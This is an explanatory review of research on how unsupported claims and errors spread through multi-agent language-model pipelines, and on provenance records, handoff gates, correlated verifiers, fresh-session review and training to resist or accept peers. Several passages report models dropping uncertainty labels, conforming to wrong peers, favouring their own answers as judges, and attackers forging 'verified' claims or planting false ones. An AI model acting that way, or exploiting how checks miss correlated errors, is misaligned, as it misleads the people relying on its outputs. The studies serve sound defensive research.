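The simplest way to pass on a claim's status is to write it in the message, but later models often leave it out. In Hu's tests, summaries lost the "unverified" status outright in 10 to 13% of cases, and memory notes lost it in 36 to 90%.

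A system can instead require separate source and status fields at every handoff, so software can easily detect a missing one. However, a tidy format can make a weak claim look stronger. In Bronder's example, an agent's unchecked conclusion about a customer comes back from memory with a record number and a timestamp, like a database result. A field marked "not checked" would be more useful than the record number or the timestamp.

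Software can also keep the record outside the models, where they can't shorten or reword it. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) proposes a signed receipt for every tool call, so that software can compare the model's claims with the receipts. The paper uses categories from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy to sort claims by whether they quote a tool's output, draw an inference from it, repeat an outside source, report that a search found nothing, or have no basis. In the Boeing pipeline, a receipt could reveal that the Researcher's figure differed from the one in the filing its tool had returned.

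A receipt proves what a tool returned, but that output may still be false. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) states the same limit for its design, which checks an agent's claims about its past against a store of accepted records.

An outside log also has to connect sentences to their sources after a model has reworded them. *LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well software can do this. The system finds the passage in each input that is closest in meaning to an output sentence, then picks the best match. On answers to ten Chinese web questions, it correctly identified 66 to 79% of sentences as coming from the user, a web page or the model's own knowledge, depending on which model wrote the answers. When the researchers combined the questions into longer sessions, accuracy was 55 to 63%. The log could help a person investigate an error, but it is too unreliable to settle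 where a claim came from.

### Five models pass on an unsupported claim

In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) tested whether provenance fields keep claims from changing as models pass them on. They used claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset based on Wikipedia, and chose ones that could not be judged true or false from the available evidence.

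Each claim went through five model calls in a row. Every model was told to write a "concise verified summary" for the next one, although no step included any verification. In the baseline, the models received and returned plain text. In the other condition, they received the claim with its support status, source, evidence and history, and returned all of these as JSON, a text format with named fields. Neither condition added new evidence along the way.

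The researchers used five small open models: Qwen3 8B, Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Granite 3.3 8B. They ran chains with the same model at all five steps, and a mixed chain with the models in that order. They repeated every run three times with different random seeds.

They compared each output with the original claim, using a small model that estimates whether one text implies another. If each text implied the other, the output counted as equivalent. If the output implied the original but not the reverse, it had kept the claim and added something, so it counted as expanded. They also split each output into short factual units and calculated

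unsupported share = units supported by neither the original claim nor the evidence / all units

The table shows the results after the fifth step. The single-model figures are averages over the five models.

| | One model, plain text | One model, with record | Mixed chain, plain text | Mixed chain, with record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent (%) | 62.67 | 96.95 | 31.33 | 95.73 |
| Expanded (%) | 14.67 | 0.49 | 28.93 | 0.67 |
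| Contracted (%) | 3.87 | 0.04 | 6.73 | 0.13 |
| Contradicted (%) | 11.37 | 1.57 | 20.67 | 2.07 |
| Drifted or lost (%) | 7.43 | 0.95 | 12.33 | 1.40 |
| Unsupported share | 0.311 | 0.021 | 0.590 | 0.029 |

In the mixed chain, fewer than a third of the claims kept their meaning in plain text, but almost 96% did with records.

Most of the damage in the mixed chain came late. After Qwen, Gemma and Llama, 79.27% of the plain-text outputs were still equivalent to the original, but only 41.60% were after Mistral. Mistral may rewrite more freely than the others, in which case mixing models is not itself the problem. The order of the models never changed, so the experiment can't separate a model's effect from the effect of its place in the chain.

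### Did the models just copy the claim?

The results with records look a lot like copying. In the mixed chain, every output from the first three models was equivalent to the original, and the measured distance in meaning between each output and the original was 0.000 at all three steps. Identical texts have a distance of zero, and even a faithful paraphrase would normally score a little higher.

The format may have encouraged this. A model that has to return claim, source and evidence fields can easily copy what it received into them, whatever the status field contains, and is less likely to rephrase than a model that has to write a plain-text summary.

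The experiment would need a condition with the same JSON format but no provenance to show whether the provenance mattered. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026), a study of how models hand over task requirements, includes a comparable condition, with structured fields but no checking, to isolate the effect of structure. Cao and Dou have no such control, and they say future work should test the parts of their framework separately. Changing the status field from "unsupported" to "supported" would be another useful test. If the claims stayed just as stable, the label probably wasn't what protected them.

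Copying would still have prevented many of the lost hedges described earlier, which came from needless rewriting. But software can pass a claim along unchanged without a model. Copying also wouldn't help at a step like the Analyst's, where the model has to turn one claim into another.

A stable claim can also be wrong. Some of the FEVER claims may be false, and a model that contradicts a false claim improves the text. With one model throughout, records cut contradictions from 11.37% to 1.57%, but some of the contradictions they prevented may have been corrections. Similarly, an "unsupported" addition may be true background knowledge that the evidence didn't cover.

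The records were less stable than the claims. In the mixed chain, Mistral returned a complete record only 64.60% of the time. Granite, the next model, scored 99.93%, but this score compares its output with the record it received, so it doesn't show that the original record was still intact after all five steps.

### Whether readers act on the label

None of the models in Cao and Dou's experiment had to answer a question or make a decision based on the claim, so the results can't show whether reading "unsupported" makes a model less likely to accept the claim.

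The best evidence that labels might help comes from Kwon's access requests. When a stored note about Alice's administrator status included the words "recorded but never verified", each of the five models granted at most 1% of requests. But the models accepted a flat statement about as readily whether it had no source, an ordinary source or a forged authoritative one.

An "unverified tool" label had little effect in Gong and colleagues' tests. It described the producer of a whole draft, while Kwon's phrase described the one claim on which the decision depended. The decisions also differed. In Kwon's test, refusing access was an obvious response to an unverified record, but the models in Gong's tests still had to answer a question. Both differences could explain the results, and nobody has varied them separately.

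If models respond mainly to a claim's stated status, a model might believe a false claim that another model or an attacker has marked as verified. Kwon concludes that no single memory should be enough to justify a decision, and that telling true records from false ones requires a separate source.

### A record that can stop a claim

Xie and colleagues built a system that uses provenance to decide what a downstream model can read. It sits between the agents and keeps a lineage graph of claims, with their sources, times and relations to one another. The graph separates confirmed claims from unverified ones.

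When an agent sends a message, GPT-4o-mini splits it into atomic claims, each small enough to check alone. A smaller model then compares each claim with those already confirmed. If the claim follows from them, the system passes it on. If the claim contradicts them, the system returns the message to its author with the conflicting evidence and asks for a rewrite. After a fixed number of failed attempts, the system removes the claim and passes on the rest of the message.

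Many claims neither follow from the confirmed ones nor contradict them. The fastest of the system's three modes tags these as uncertain and passes them on. The balanced mode verifies those from influential agents, such as one that summarises the others' work. The strict mode verifies all of them by searching for evidence and having GPT-4o-mini judge it.

Suppose the system were monitoring the Boeing pipeline and had no confirmed figure for the company's costs. The fastest mode would let the $71.2 billion through with an uncertainty tag. The strict mode would search for evidence and could correct the number if it found the filing.

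The researchers planted one false claim in each run of three agent frameworks, using data analysis, mathematics and general knowledge tasks. Some claims were worded plainly and others were worded to look legitimate. The table compares the three modes with having agents review their own messages and with AGrail, an existing tool that blocks whole messages it judges unsafe. Tokens are the word fragments that models process, and they largely determine the cost. The last two columns are averages over runs that produced a usable result without the error.

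| Method | Final result free of the error (%) | Usable and free of the error (%) | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32 | 32 | 12,749 | 92 |
| Lineage graph, fastest | 89 | 88 | 21,227 | 150 |
| Lineage graph, balanced | 93 | 91 | 30,844 | 180 |
| Lineage graph, strict | 94 | 93 | 57,610 | 218 |
| AGrail | 79 | 11 | 19,902 | 99 |

The lineage graph kept the planted claim out of the final result in at least 89% of runs in every mode. AGrail often kept it out too, but usually left the agents without a usable result. This difference is a good argument for removing single claims instead of whole messages.

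The 89% average includes the plainly worded claims, which usually failed to spread even without protection. For the more persuasive claims alone, the table's three modes average about 86%, 90% and 93%. Results also varied between frameworks, and in the worst case the fastest mode kept the error out of only 58.3% of runs, compared with 85.0% for the strict mode.

### Was it the record or the checking?

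Xie and colleagues also removed parts of the strict system and found that identifying bad claims helped very little unless the system could keep them from the next agent. With no protection, 2.2% of final results were free of the error. When the system could screen and verify claims but not block them or send them back, this rose only to 3.1%, even though this version used more tokens than any other in the comparison.

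Without screening and verification, 14.4% of results were free of the error. Because the researchers removed both together, this test can't separate the effect of comparison with the graph from that of the search for new evidence. The three modes give a rough idea of the separate effects. Full verification added about five percentage points over the fastest mode on average, and 27 points in the worst case, but used almost three times as many tokens.

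Most of the average benefit therefore didn't require verifying uncertain claims. But the fastest mode does more than label claims, because it also blocks those that contradict confirmed ones. This requires the confirmed claims to be reliable, and it would miss an error that contradicts none of them. The uncertainty tags may also have helped, but no condition tested them alone.

The comparison step can make mistakes. In a small test with human labels, the screening model wrongly passed 2.3% of claims that did not follow from the confirmed ones, compared with 20.5% for GPT-4o-mini in the same role. Verification also relied on a knowledge base the researchers built, so the strict mode might catch fewer errors on subjects where good evidence is harder to find.

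### Grading everyone who handled the claim

Checking every claim takes a lot of work, so a system might instead judge a claim by the reliability of the models and tools that passed it on. *Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) takes this idea from the study of hadith, reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did. Muslim scholars recorded the chain of people who had transmitted each report and graded those people for honesty and accuracy.

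In Raja's design, the transmitters are sources, data-extraction programs, models and human contributors. Each gets one of four grades, from reliable to rejected, for each subject. A new version of a model starts without a grade. A chain gets the grade of its weakest member, and a chain with a missing step can't rank above "weak". A second, independent chain can raise a claim's grade, but chains that share a model family or an original source don't count as independent.

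The system also compares the claim with what it has stored. It then serves the claim, holds it for human review or rejects it, depending on both the chain and the content. In one example, a physics text gives a photon's momentum as Planck's constant divided by its wavelength, while a stored page gives momentum as mass times velocity. The system sends the conflict to a person, who notes that the formulas apply in different circumstances.

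The weakest-link rule is simple, but it doesn't account for the length of the chain. A chain of ten equally reliable models would get the same grade as a single model, although each extra step adds another chance for error. Raja acknowledges a related problem. Repeated passes through the same error-prone transmitter should count as worse than one pass, but the current software doesn't treat them that way.

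Raja tested the design on 20,000 claims from physics textbooks, with artificial errors such as changed digits and reversed signs. Two simulated extraction programs had error rates of 1% and 18%, and two simulated models had rates of 2% and 15%. The system used audits of some of the claims to grade three of the four roughly correctly, but it never graded the extraction program with the 18% error rate. Raja attributes this to a lack of audited claims in each subject. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the setup, which chose between the two extraction programs with equal probability for each claim.

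The system served no corrupted claims, but it never served more than 4.8% of claims in the main comparison, so Raja couldn't compare its error rate with that of a less selective system. Looser grading rules raised this share to 10%, but made the grades less accurate. The main obstacle was the content check, which relied on overlapping words and was inconclusive for most real sentences.

The experiment shows that software can trace a rejected claim to a badly graded transmitter. It doesn't measure how a model would respond to the grades, because no downstream model read them. Basing grades on audits has one clear advantage over asking models to rate themselves. Raja cites work by Prakash showing that assigning tasks by self-reported quality can do worse than assigning them at random when agents can exaggerate.

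### Passing on a model's internal uncertainty

A grade reflects a model's past performance, but a usually reliable model can still be unsure about a particular claim. Shi and colleagues propose attaching what they call latent uncertainty, information from the model's internal activations, to its message. The model that receives it could then decide whether to accept the message, check it, ask for clarification or try another approach.

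They suggest three ways to do this. A small predictor could turn the activations into a risk score, which is easy to use but doesn't explain the doubt. The system could convert the activations into a few extra inputs for the downstream model, in the numerical form that model uses internally for words. Or it could pass on part of the upstream model's internal state directly, which preserves the most information but requires the two models to be compatible.

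The evidence for the idea is their experiment with a small model, described earlier. A predictor that saw only the answer classified 70.3% of cases correctly, compared with 89.3% for one that also had the activations. This shows that the activations contain additional information that could be passed on, but not that passing it on would improve later decisions.

The method needs access to the models' internals, which companies often don't provide. A pipeline that combines closed models from several companies would have to rely on scores or words instead. People also can't read the signal, so Shi and colleagues recommend pairing it with a readable summary when someone needs to inspect it.

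## Warnings, message removal and checks between steps

A developer who builds a pipeline from closed models can't read the models' internal signals, but can still change what each model receives. The simplest way is to add a warning to the prompt. The software can also withhold a doubtful message, or check and correct it before passing it to the next model.

### Warnings and rewards in the prompt

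Gong and colleagues tested several warnings about upstream errors. The most general one was "Note: the upstream message may contain errors." The most specific one named the wrong answer and the evidence that contradicted it. On BIRD and MuSiQue, the specific warning helped most and the general one helped less. An equally specific warning about a made-up conflict didn't help, so the models were using the information in the warning, not just reading more carefully because of its tone.

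But a developer has to find the error before writing the specific warning. The result shows that a downstream model can use a check well, but it doesn't show that a warning can replace the check.

Wynn and colleagues tried offering a reward instead. The idea came from political surveys, where people give less partisan answers to factual questions if they earn money for correct ones. The researchers told each debater in the prompt that it would receive a payoff of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and that its goal was to maximise the total. Changes from right to wrong answers did not fall significantly, and in many cases they became more common.

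The comparison with surveys may not fit. Some respondents probably know the right answer and need a reason to give it, whereas a debater that mistakes a wrong answer for the right one would give the wrong answer whatever the payoff. The payoff also existed only in the prompt. All three models were small and from 2023 and 2024, so newer models might respond differently.

### When removing a message pays

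If a model can't ignore a wrong message, the software can take the message out. Gong and colleagues measured how this affected GPT-4o-mini when it had its own evidence. On BIRD, removing messages with wrong answers raised accuracy by 10.9 points, but removing messages with right answers lowered it by 20.7 points. The upstream answer was wrong on 61.3% of the questions, so removing every message changed accuracy by

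0.613 × 10.9 − 0.387 × 20.7 = −1.3 points

To do better, the system needs a detector that picks out the wrong messages. The detector's precision is the share of the messages it flags that really are wrong. Removal breaks even when the gains from wrong messages equal the losses from right ones:

precision × gain = (1 − precision) × loss

break-even precision = loss / (loss + gain)

On BIRD, this gives 20.7 / (20.7 + 10.9), or about 66%. The table shows the same calculation for two other benchmarks. Its last two rows give the results when Gemini 2.5 Pro was the detector and read each message together with the evidence.

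| | BIRD | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream answers that were wrong (%) | 61.3 | 43.8 | 13.3 |
| Gain from removing wrong messages (points) | 10.9 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| Loss from removing right messages (points) | 20.7 | 18.9 | 25.4 |
| Break-even precision (%) | 66 | 74 | 94 |
| Gemini's precision (%) | 91.8 | 81.1 | 35.0 |
| Change in accuracy with Gemini as detector (points) | +6.0 | +1.4 | −1.2 |

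Gong and colleagues report break-even figures of 66% for BIRD and 94% for 2WikiMultihopQA, and the formula reproduces both. They report losses of 20.7 to 25.4 points, but their overall results imply a loss of 18.9 points for MuSiQue, slightly below that range. The 94% figure is rough because only 16 upstream answers on 2WikiMultihopQA were wrong.

Removing flagged messages helped on the two benchmarks where Gemini's precision was above the break-even point and hurt on the one where it was below. High precision is harder to achieve when most messages are right, because false alarms can outnumber the errors caught even if the false-alarm rate is low. On 2WikiMultihopQA, 13 of the 20 messages that Gemini flagged had the right answer.

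The formula assumes that flagged messages are typical. For BIRD, it predicts a gain of about 3.4 points from Gemini's flags, but the observed gain was 6.0. The errors that Gemini could spot may also have been the ones that GPT-4o-mini could most easily avoid without the message. But these results are uncertain. Some of the gain may have come from a second attempt, because simply rerunning GPT-4o-mini on the flagged questions raised accuracy by 4.7 points.

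Giving the flagged questions to a different model, without the message, worked better. Accuracy rose by 9.3 points on BIRD, 7.5 on MuSiQue and 2.7 on 2WikiMultihopQA. Much of the gain reflects the replacement models' greater ability, but perhaps not all of it. GPT-4.1-mini was about as good as GPT-4o-mini at answering BIRD questions alone, yet on the questions with wrong messages it raised accuracy by 17.4 points, compared with 10.9 points when GPT-4o-mini answered without the message. Gong and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro only to find errors, so we don't know whether letting it answer the flagged questions would have worked even better.

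Methods that asked the same model to check its work helped much less. In one, the model verified its own answer by questioning itself, and in another, a model acting as a judge repaired the answer. Both raised accuracy on BIRD by only 0.7 points.

### Gates at every handoff

Removing a whole message also removes whatever was right in it, whereas a gate between steps can correct one figure and let the rest through. Singh and Pawar tested this in their four-model financial pipeline, where the models turn figures into ratios and prose that are progressively harder to check. They planted the same 346 errors under three conditions, with Gemini 2.5 Flash in every role.

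The first condition had no checks. In the second, a program checked the numbers in the final report. In the third, the same kind of program checked the numbers at each of the three handoffs, marked the wrong ones and added an instruction for the next model to use the corrected figures.

| | No checks | Final check | Gates at handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors surviving in the report (%) | 60.7 | 58.4 | 16.2 |
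| Reports free of planted errors (%) | 18.6 | 20.0 | 68.6 |
| Rated quality (1–5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method. The gates clearly worked, but the comparison with the final check isn't fair. The final check could detect errors but couldn't correct the report or send it back, so it had no way to lower the survival rate. A better test would let the final check send the report back with the right figures. Early gates might still work better, since a late correction would also have to undo every ratio and explanation based on the wrong figure, but this experiment doesn't measure that advantage.

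The gates also had reference answers to compare the numbers with. A pipeline working on a new question may have the company's filing but won't have reference answers, so its gates would probably catch fewer errors.

The gates may have lowered report quality, but the evidence is unclear. Reports from the gated pipeline scored 0.51 points lower than those with a final check, but only 0.23 points lower than those with no checks. The two conditions without gates differed by 0.28 points even though neither corrected anything, so some of these differences are probably noise. The rating also measured only internal consistency, not accuracy.

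But some of the loss may be real. In 87 of the gates' 266 interventions, the next model dropped the wrong figure but didn't use the right one, which left a gap in the report. Singh and Pawar found only one false alarm among the interventions, so false alarms were not the problem. They suggest putting the correct value directly into the next model's input instead of relying on the model to follow a note.

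### Why the miss rates don't multiply

Singh and Pawar also offer a formula for predicting how many errors will survive a series of gates. If gate k misses a share sₖ of the errors, then

survival = s₁ × s₂ × s₃

Their three gates missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of the errors. Multiplying these rates gives a prediction that 10.6% of errors would get past all three. They compare this with the 16.2% of errors that survived in the final reports, and attribute the difference to rounding and changes of format. The share of errors that all three gates missed is a more direct comparison, and it was 23.1%, more than twice the prediction. Fewer errors survived in the reports, presumably because some of the missed figures dropped out of the text anyway, as many did without any checks.

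Multiplying the miss rates is valid only if the gates miss errors independently. The first gate missed 85 errors. If the misses had been independent, the other two gates would have caught about 48 of those 85, adding 14 percentage points to the share caught. They caught five, adding 1.5 points; the first gate had already found most of the errors they detected.

This isn't surprising, because all three gates used the same method. If a program can't match a value because of the number's format or units, a second copy will often fail for the same reason. By then, the Analyst may also have turned the number into a ratio that has no match in the reference.

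The later gates may still have helped remove errors that the first gate had already flagged. The first gate flagged 75.4% of the errors, yet 70.2% of the planted figures were still in the Analyst's output. Only 24.6% were in the Writer's output, compared with 65.9% without gates. Perhaps the second gate repeated corrections that the Analyst hadn't followed. Singh and Pawar didn't test the first gate alone, so their claim that it is worth more than the other two combined holds for detecting new errors but may not hold for removing errors.

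### What another gate adds

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) gives a general account of why adding gates helps less than expected. Let α be the chance that a gate accepts a particular wrong answer. This chance is low for errors that are easy to spot and close to 1 for some others. The share of wrong answers that pass k similar gates is the average of αᵏ over all the errors. Unless every error is equally hard to spot, this share is larger than the average α raised to the power k.

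Suppose a check between steps accepts 30% of wrong answers. If every wrong answer has an independent 30% chance of passing each time, three such checks in a row let through 0.3³, or 2.7%. If the check instead always accepts the same 30% and always rejects the rest, three in a row still let through 30%. Real checks probably fall somewhere in between. The errors that reach a later check have already passed the earlier ones, so they are harder to catch than average.

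Han calculates an intermediate case in which half of the original answers are wrong, each gate catches 70% of the wrong ones on average, and no gate rejects a right one. The correlation between two gates' verdicts on a wrong answer is 0.3. The table shows the percentage of accepted answers that are wrong.

| Number of gates | If gates were independent | With correlated gates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 23.1 |
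| 3 | 2.6 | 8.7 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 0.0006 | 1.8 |

A developer who measured one gate and assumed that gates fail independently would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of about 3 with three gates and 20 with five. If some wrong answers get past every possible gate, adding gates can't reduce the error rate below a certain level. Suppose half of the answers are wrong and every gate accepts the same 10% of those. Then about 9% of the accepted answers will be wrong even after a thousand gates.

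Extra gates can even do harm if they sometimes reject right answers. When many right answers are likely to fail at least one gate and a few errors pass nearly every gate, a long series of gates removes right answers faster than it removes the remaining errors. These findings come from calculations and simulations, so they don't show how strongly the gates in real pipelines are correlated. But Singh and Pawar's results fit the pattern well.

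Han advises adding a different kind of check instead of another copy, such as one that uses another model family, a tool or a new source of evidence. In the Boeing pipeline, a program that recalculates growth rates and a model that reads the filing would probably miss different errors, though neither would catch everything. *Maat* (2026), which describes a system of rule-based checks for handoffs, acknowledges that the system can reject only the defects its rules cover. A rule about discounts could stop an invented discount from reaching an invoice, but it would not catch a wrong quantity.

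Shared errors also affect which cases are worth checking. In *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026) calculate what happens when nine models vote on a yes/no question and a more reliable verifier can check only about a quarter of the votes. Each model is normally wrong 20% of the time, but in 10% of cases all nine receive misleading evidence.

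If the misleading evidence makes each model wrong 80% of the time, checking close votes is the best policy. It lowers the final error rate to 7.9%, compared with 9.1% for checking votes at random. If the evidence makes each model wrong 90% of the time, checking close votes is worse than checking at random (10.0% against 9.4%). The best policy then starts with the unanimous votes and lowers the error rate to 6.7%. Of these unanimous votes, 24% are wrong, because the models are unanimous mainly when the question is easy or the evidence has misled them all.

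### Review in a fresh session

A developer can also change what the reviewer has read before the check. Models often fail to correct errors in their own turns that they would correct in a user's message, so reviewing in a new session might help.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this by having Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 pieces of work (code, technical documents and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. In one condition, the model reviewed the piece in a fresh session and saw nothing else. In the other three, it reviewed the piece once in the original session, twice in the original session, or in a fresh session that included the original request.

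The table gives the results in percent. Precision is the share of reported problems that matched a planted error, recall is the share of planted errors found, and F1 combines the two.

| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Original session, one review | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| Fresh session with original request | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
| Original session, second review | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |

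The fresh session did significantly better than a second review in the original session (p = 0.004), but not significantly better than a single review in that session (p = 0.26). The first version of Song's paper claimed a wider advantage, based on one of the three runs. The current version averages over the runs but excludes one run of the single review, because the records of that run may not be the model's actual output. If that run had been included, the fresh session would have been significantly better than all three alternatives.

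Another difference was that Claude wrote its reviews in English in the fresh sessions and in Korean in the original ones. The scoring program compared its comments with Korean descriptions of the errors, which could have favoured either kind of session. The experiment therefore gives some support for doing a second review in a fresh session, but doesn't show that a fresh session is better than one ordinary review.

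Khullar and colleagues found a clearer benefit when models rated their own patches. A fresh session may help more with a model's own mistakes than with planted ones, because the original conversation contains the reasoning that led to the mistake. In Song's test, even the best review missed more than 70% of the errors.

### Hiding who wrote what

A fresh session hides the author only if the prompt doesn't identify who wrote the text. In most debates, the prompt labels each answer as the agent's own or a peer's. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, removed these labels. They compared how often an agent switched to the other answer with how often it kept its own when two copies of the same model disagreed. An agent that couldn't tell which answer was its own should choose each about equally often on average.

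Removing the labels had the largest effect on Qwen2.5 32B when it answered medical questions. The share of disagreements in which it switched fell from 80.0% to 51.2%, and the share in which it kept its answer rose from 19.2% to 48.8%. Harmful changes, where an agent with the right answer adopted a wrong one, fell by 64.3%, while useful corrections fell by only 14.9%.

The labels made agents more likely to follow their peer in 18 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark, but removing them didn't always make agents treat both answers equally. On the same medical questions, Llama 3.1 8B went from favouring the peer's answer by 15 points to favouring its own by 16, perhaps because it could still recognise its own wording.

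These results may be compatible with Gong and colleagues' finding that labels made no detectable difference, because the two studies changed different things. Gong and colleagues changed how the prompt described the sender, while Choi and colleagues hid which of two answers was the agent's own. A model's response may depend little on whether a message comes from a teammate or a tool, and much more on whether the model can tell the message from its own answer.

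Removing the labels doesn't hide an author whose style is recognizable. Mahbub and Feng (2025) therefore changed the text itself in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*. Each judge compared its own answer to a reading comprehension question with another model's, after a separate model had replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms.

This small change made judges better at rejecting their own wrong answers. Among four judges for which the paper gives exact figures, accuracy in these cases rose by 3.2 to 6.7 percentage points, with the largest gain for Mistral Small, from 26.8% to 33.5%. The edits had much less effect when a judge compared two other models' answers, and human raters saw no difference in quality, so the judges weren't simply marking down worse writing.

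A judge that trusts its own answers less may also reject some correct ones. When Mahbub and Feng included those cases, overall accuracy rose for six of nine judges and fell for three. The changes ranged from a fall of 2.8% for DeepSeek-V3 to a rise of 5.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. DeepSeek-V3 was one of the stronger judges, so the method doesn't reliably help the models developers would most want to use.

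Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove the differences in style completely by having each judge paraphrase the other model's answer. They expected self-preference to fall further, but it rose. With both answers in the same style, the judges apparently recognised their own answers by their content and chose the ones they agreed with.

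## Training models to judge what other models tell them

Training can change how a model responds to what it reads, whereas gates, fresh sessions and hidden labels change what it is shown. The training has to teach the model to judge messages well rather than to distrust them all. A model that rejected every message would never give up a right answer for a wrong one, but it would also miss every useful correction.

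Suppose a model receives 100 messages that disagree with its own answers. The message is right in 60 cases, and the model is right in the other 40. The table shows the outcome counts for three ways of responding.

| Message and response | Effect | Rejects everything | Accepts everything | Judges each message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | Mistake corrected | 0 | 60 | 48 |
| Right, rejected | Mistake kept | 60 | 0 | 12 |
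| Wrong, accepted | Right answer lost | 0 | 40 | 12 |
| Wrong, rejected | Right answer kept | 40 | 0 | 28 |

The model that rejects everything has a resistance of 100%, because it keeps all 40 of its right answers. But its total score is also 40, the same as if it had received no messages. The model that accepts everything gets 60 right. The third model has a resistance of only 70%, but it gets 76 right.

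### Why resistance costs corrections

In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) measured both sides of this trade-off in 23 open models. Each model saw simulated peers agree either on a wrong answer to a question it had got right alone, or on the right answer to a question it had got wrong. The first case measures the model's resistance, and the second measures its receptivity, the share of its mistakes that it corrects.

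They tried five prompts meant to make models conform less. On MMLU, each lowered receptivity by more than it raised resistance. The strongest raised resistance by 7.9 points and lowered receptivity by 15.3. Such a prompt can still help if most of the messages are wrong. Counting only disagreements in which one side is right, the strongest prompt's gains and losses cancel out when the model is right in 15.3 / (15.3 + 7.9), or about 66%, of them.

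One of the five prompts asked the model to decide on the merits and to favour neither its own answer nor its peers'. With this prompt, resistance still rose only 4.9 points, and receptivity fell 10.7. A model that can't check an answer can't tell a confident wrong peer from a confident right one, so an instruction can only make it more or less willing to follow both.

Reasoning before answering did better, but only on some questions. In MMLU subjects where a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics, it raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. It had no clear effect on either in subjects that depend on recall. Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects this way after seeing a similar pattern across datasets, which weakens the evidence a little. However, a rater who knew nothing about the study classified 56 of the 57 subjects the same way.

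A model therefore needs an independent basis for judging a message, such as its own reasoning, the sender's past record or evidence for the claim. The training methods below differ mainly in which of these they teach the model to use.

### Training for both kinds of case

Early work focused on making models resist influence. Hussain and Nielbo cite a 2023 paper by Jerry Wei and colleagues, *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, as showing that targeted training data can make models less sycophantic towards people. They add that this line of work didn't measure the drawbacks of such resistance.

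*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) compared models trained to resist persuasion, to accept it, or to do each when appropriate. Models trained only to resist got better at rejecting wrong answers but largely lost the ability to accept right ones, and models trained only to accept generally showed the opposite pattern. Training on both gave the best overall accuracy on a test split equally between cases where the model should resist and cases where it should accept.

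The study also paired a large Llama model with a small one and measured the pair's accuracy after a discussion. Accuracy normally depended on which model spoke first. Training only to resist or only to accept didn't remove this dependence and made the pair less accurate, while balanced training gave good results whichever model spoke first. Later studies have added larger groups, records of past answers and rules about evidence.

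### Reinforcement learning on KAIROS

Song and colleagues used KAIROS, their simulated quiz contest, to compare prompting with two kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate correct answers written in a fixed format. In reinforcement learning, the model attempted each question several times, and training made the rewarded attempts more likely. The most successful version rewarded only a correct final answer and did not restrict how the model reasoned.

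They trained five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 10,000 examples. Every example included invented peers and a history of earlier rounds, except in separate reinforcement learning runs, which left both out. The table shows average accuracy in percent, weighted by the number of questions in each category.

| Method | Alone | Among peers | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.0 | 51.3 | −3.7 |
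| Supervised fine-tuning | 53.3 | 44.2 | −9.1 |
| Reinforcement learning with peers | 65.6 | 60.7 | −4.9 |

The first row uses 40.0% for Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on reasoning questions when answering alone, the average of its scores on the three reasoning sets. The paper's summary gives 53.5%, which doesn't match those scores. The paper is also inconsistent about whether reinforcement learning made models more sensitive to their peers. By these averages, it made them slightly more sensitive, but the trained models still finished about nine points ahead of the untrained ones.

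Supervised fine-tuning made the models easier to sway. The share of right answers they kept fell by about 16 points, and the share of mistakes they corrected rose by about seven points. Reinforcement learning also improved correction, but kept the share of right answers they held on to within about a point of its original level.

Prompting had mixed results. Average accuracy among peers was 52.4% with a prompt that encouraged the model to be confident and 48.2% with one that asked it to reflect on its first answer. The confidence prompt raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on reasoning questions from 46% to 68% when it answered alone, but only from 46% to 48% among peers.

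Reinforcement learning without peers had a similar weakness. On reasoning questions, models trained this way averaged 68.3% alone and 56.9% among peers. Models trained with peers averaged 65.0% alone and 59.5% among peers, so testing models only on their own would have favored the method that did worse in a group.

The choice of training questions mattered too. When Song and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B only on questions it had originally got wrong, it scored 61% among peers, compared with 73% after training on the full set. Its score when answering alone was about the same. One possible reason is that training never penalised the model for abandoning a right answer, because it had none to begin with on these questions. The smaller training set may also have contributed.

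The gains carried over to test questions from datasets not used in training, but the contest format and the peers' three scripted behaviours were the same in training and testing. Some of the gain over untrained models may also come from reasoning, because the standard test prompt asked for an answer "without any other information", while reinforcement learning encouraged models to reason first.

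### Learning which peers are reliable

A model that can't solve a question may still be able to tell which peers usually get such questions right. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) first tested whether models learn to do this when simply shown their peers' past answers. They trained small models with one peer that was always right and one that was always wrong, then swapped the two peers' behaviour. Accuracy changed little, especially when the peers showed their reasoning, because the models had mostly ignored the past answers and judged the current messages.

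The solution separates judging how reliable the peers are from answering a new question. In the first stage, the model sees only earlier questions and each peer's answers to them, and writes a profile of how reliable the peers are. The history doesn't mark which answers were correct, so the model has to work that out itself. In the second stage, the profile replaces the history, and the model answers a new question after reading its peers' answers.

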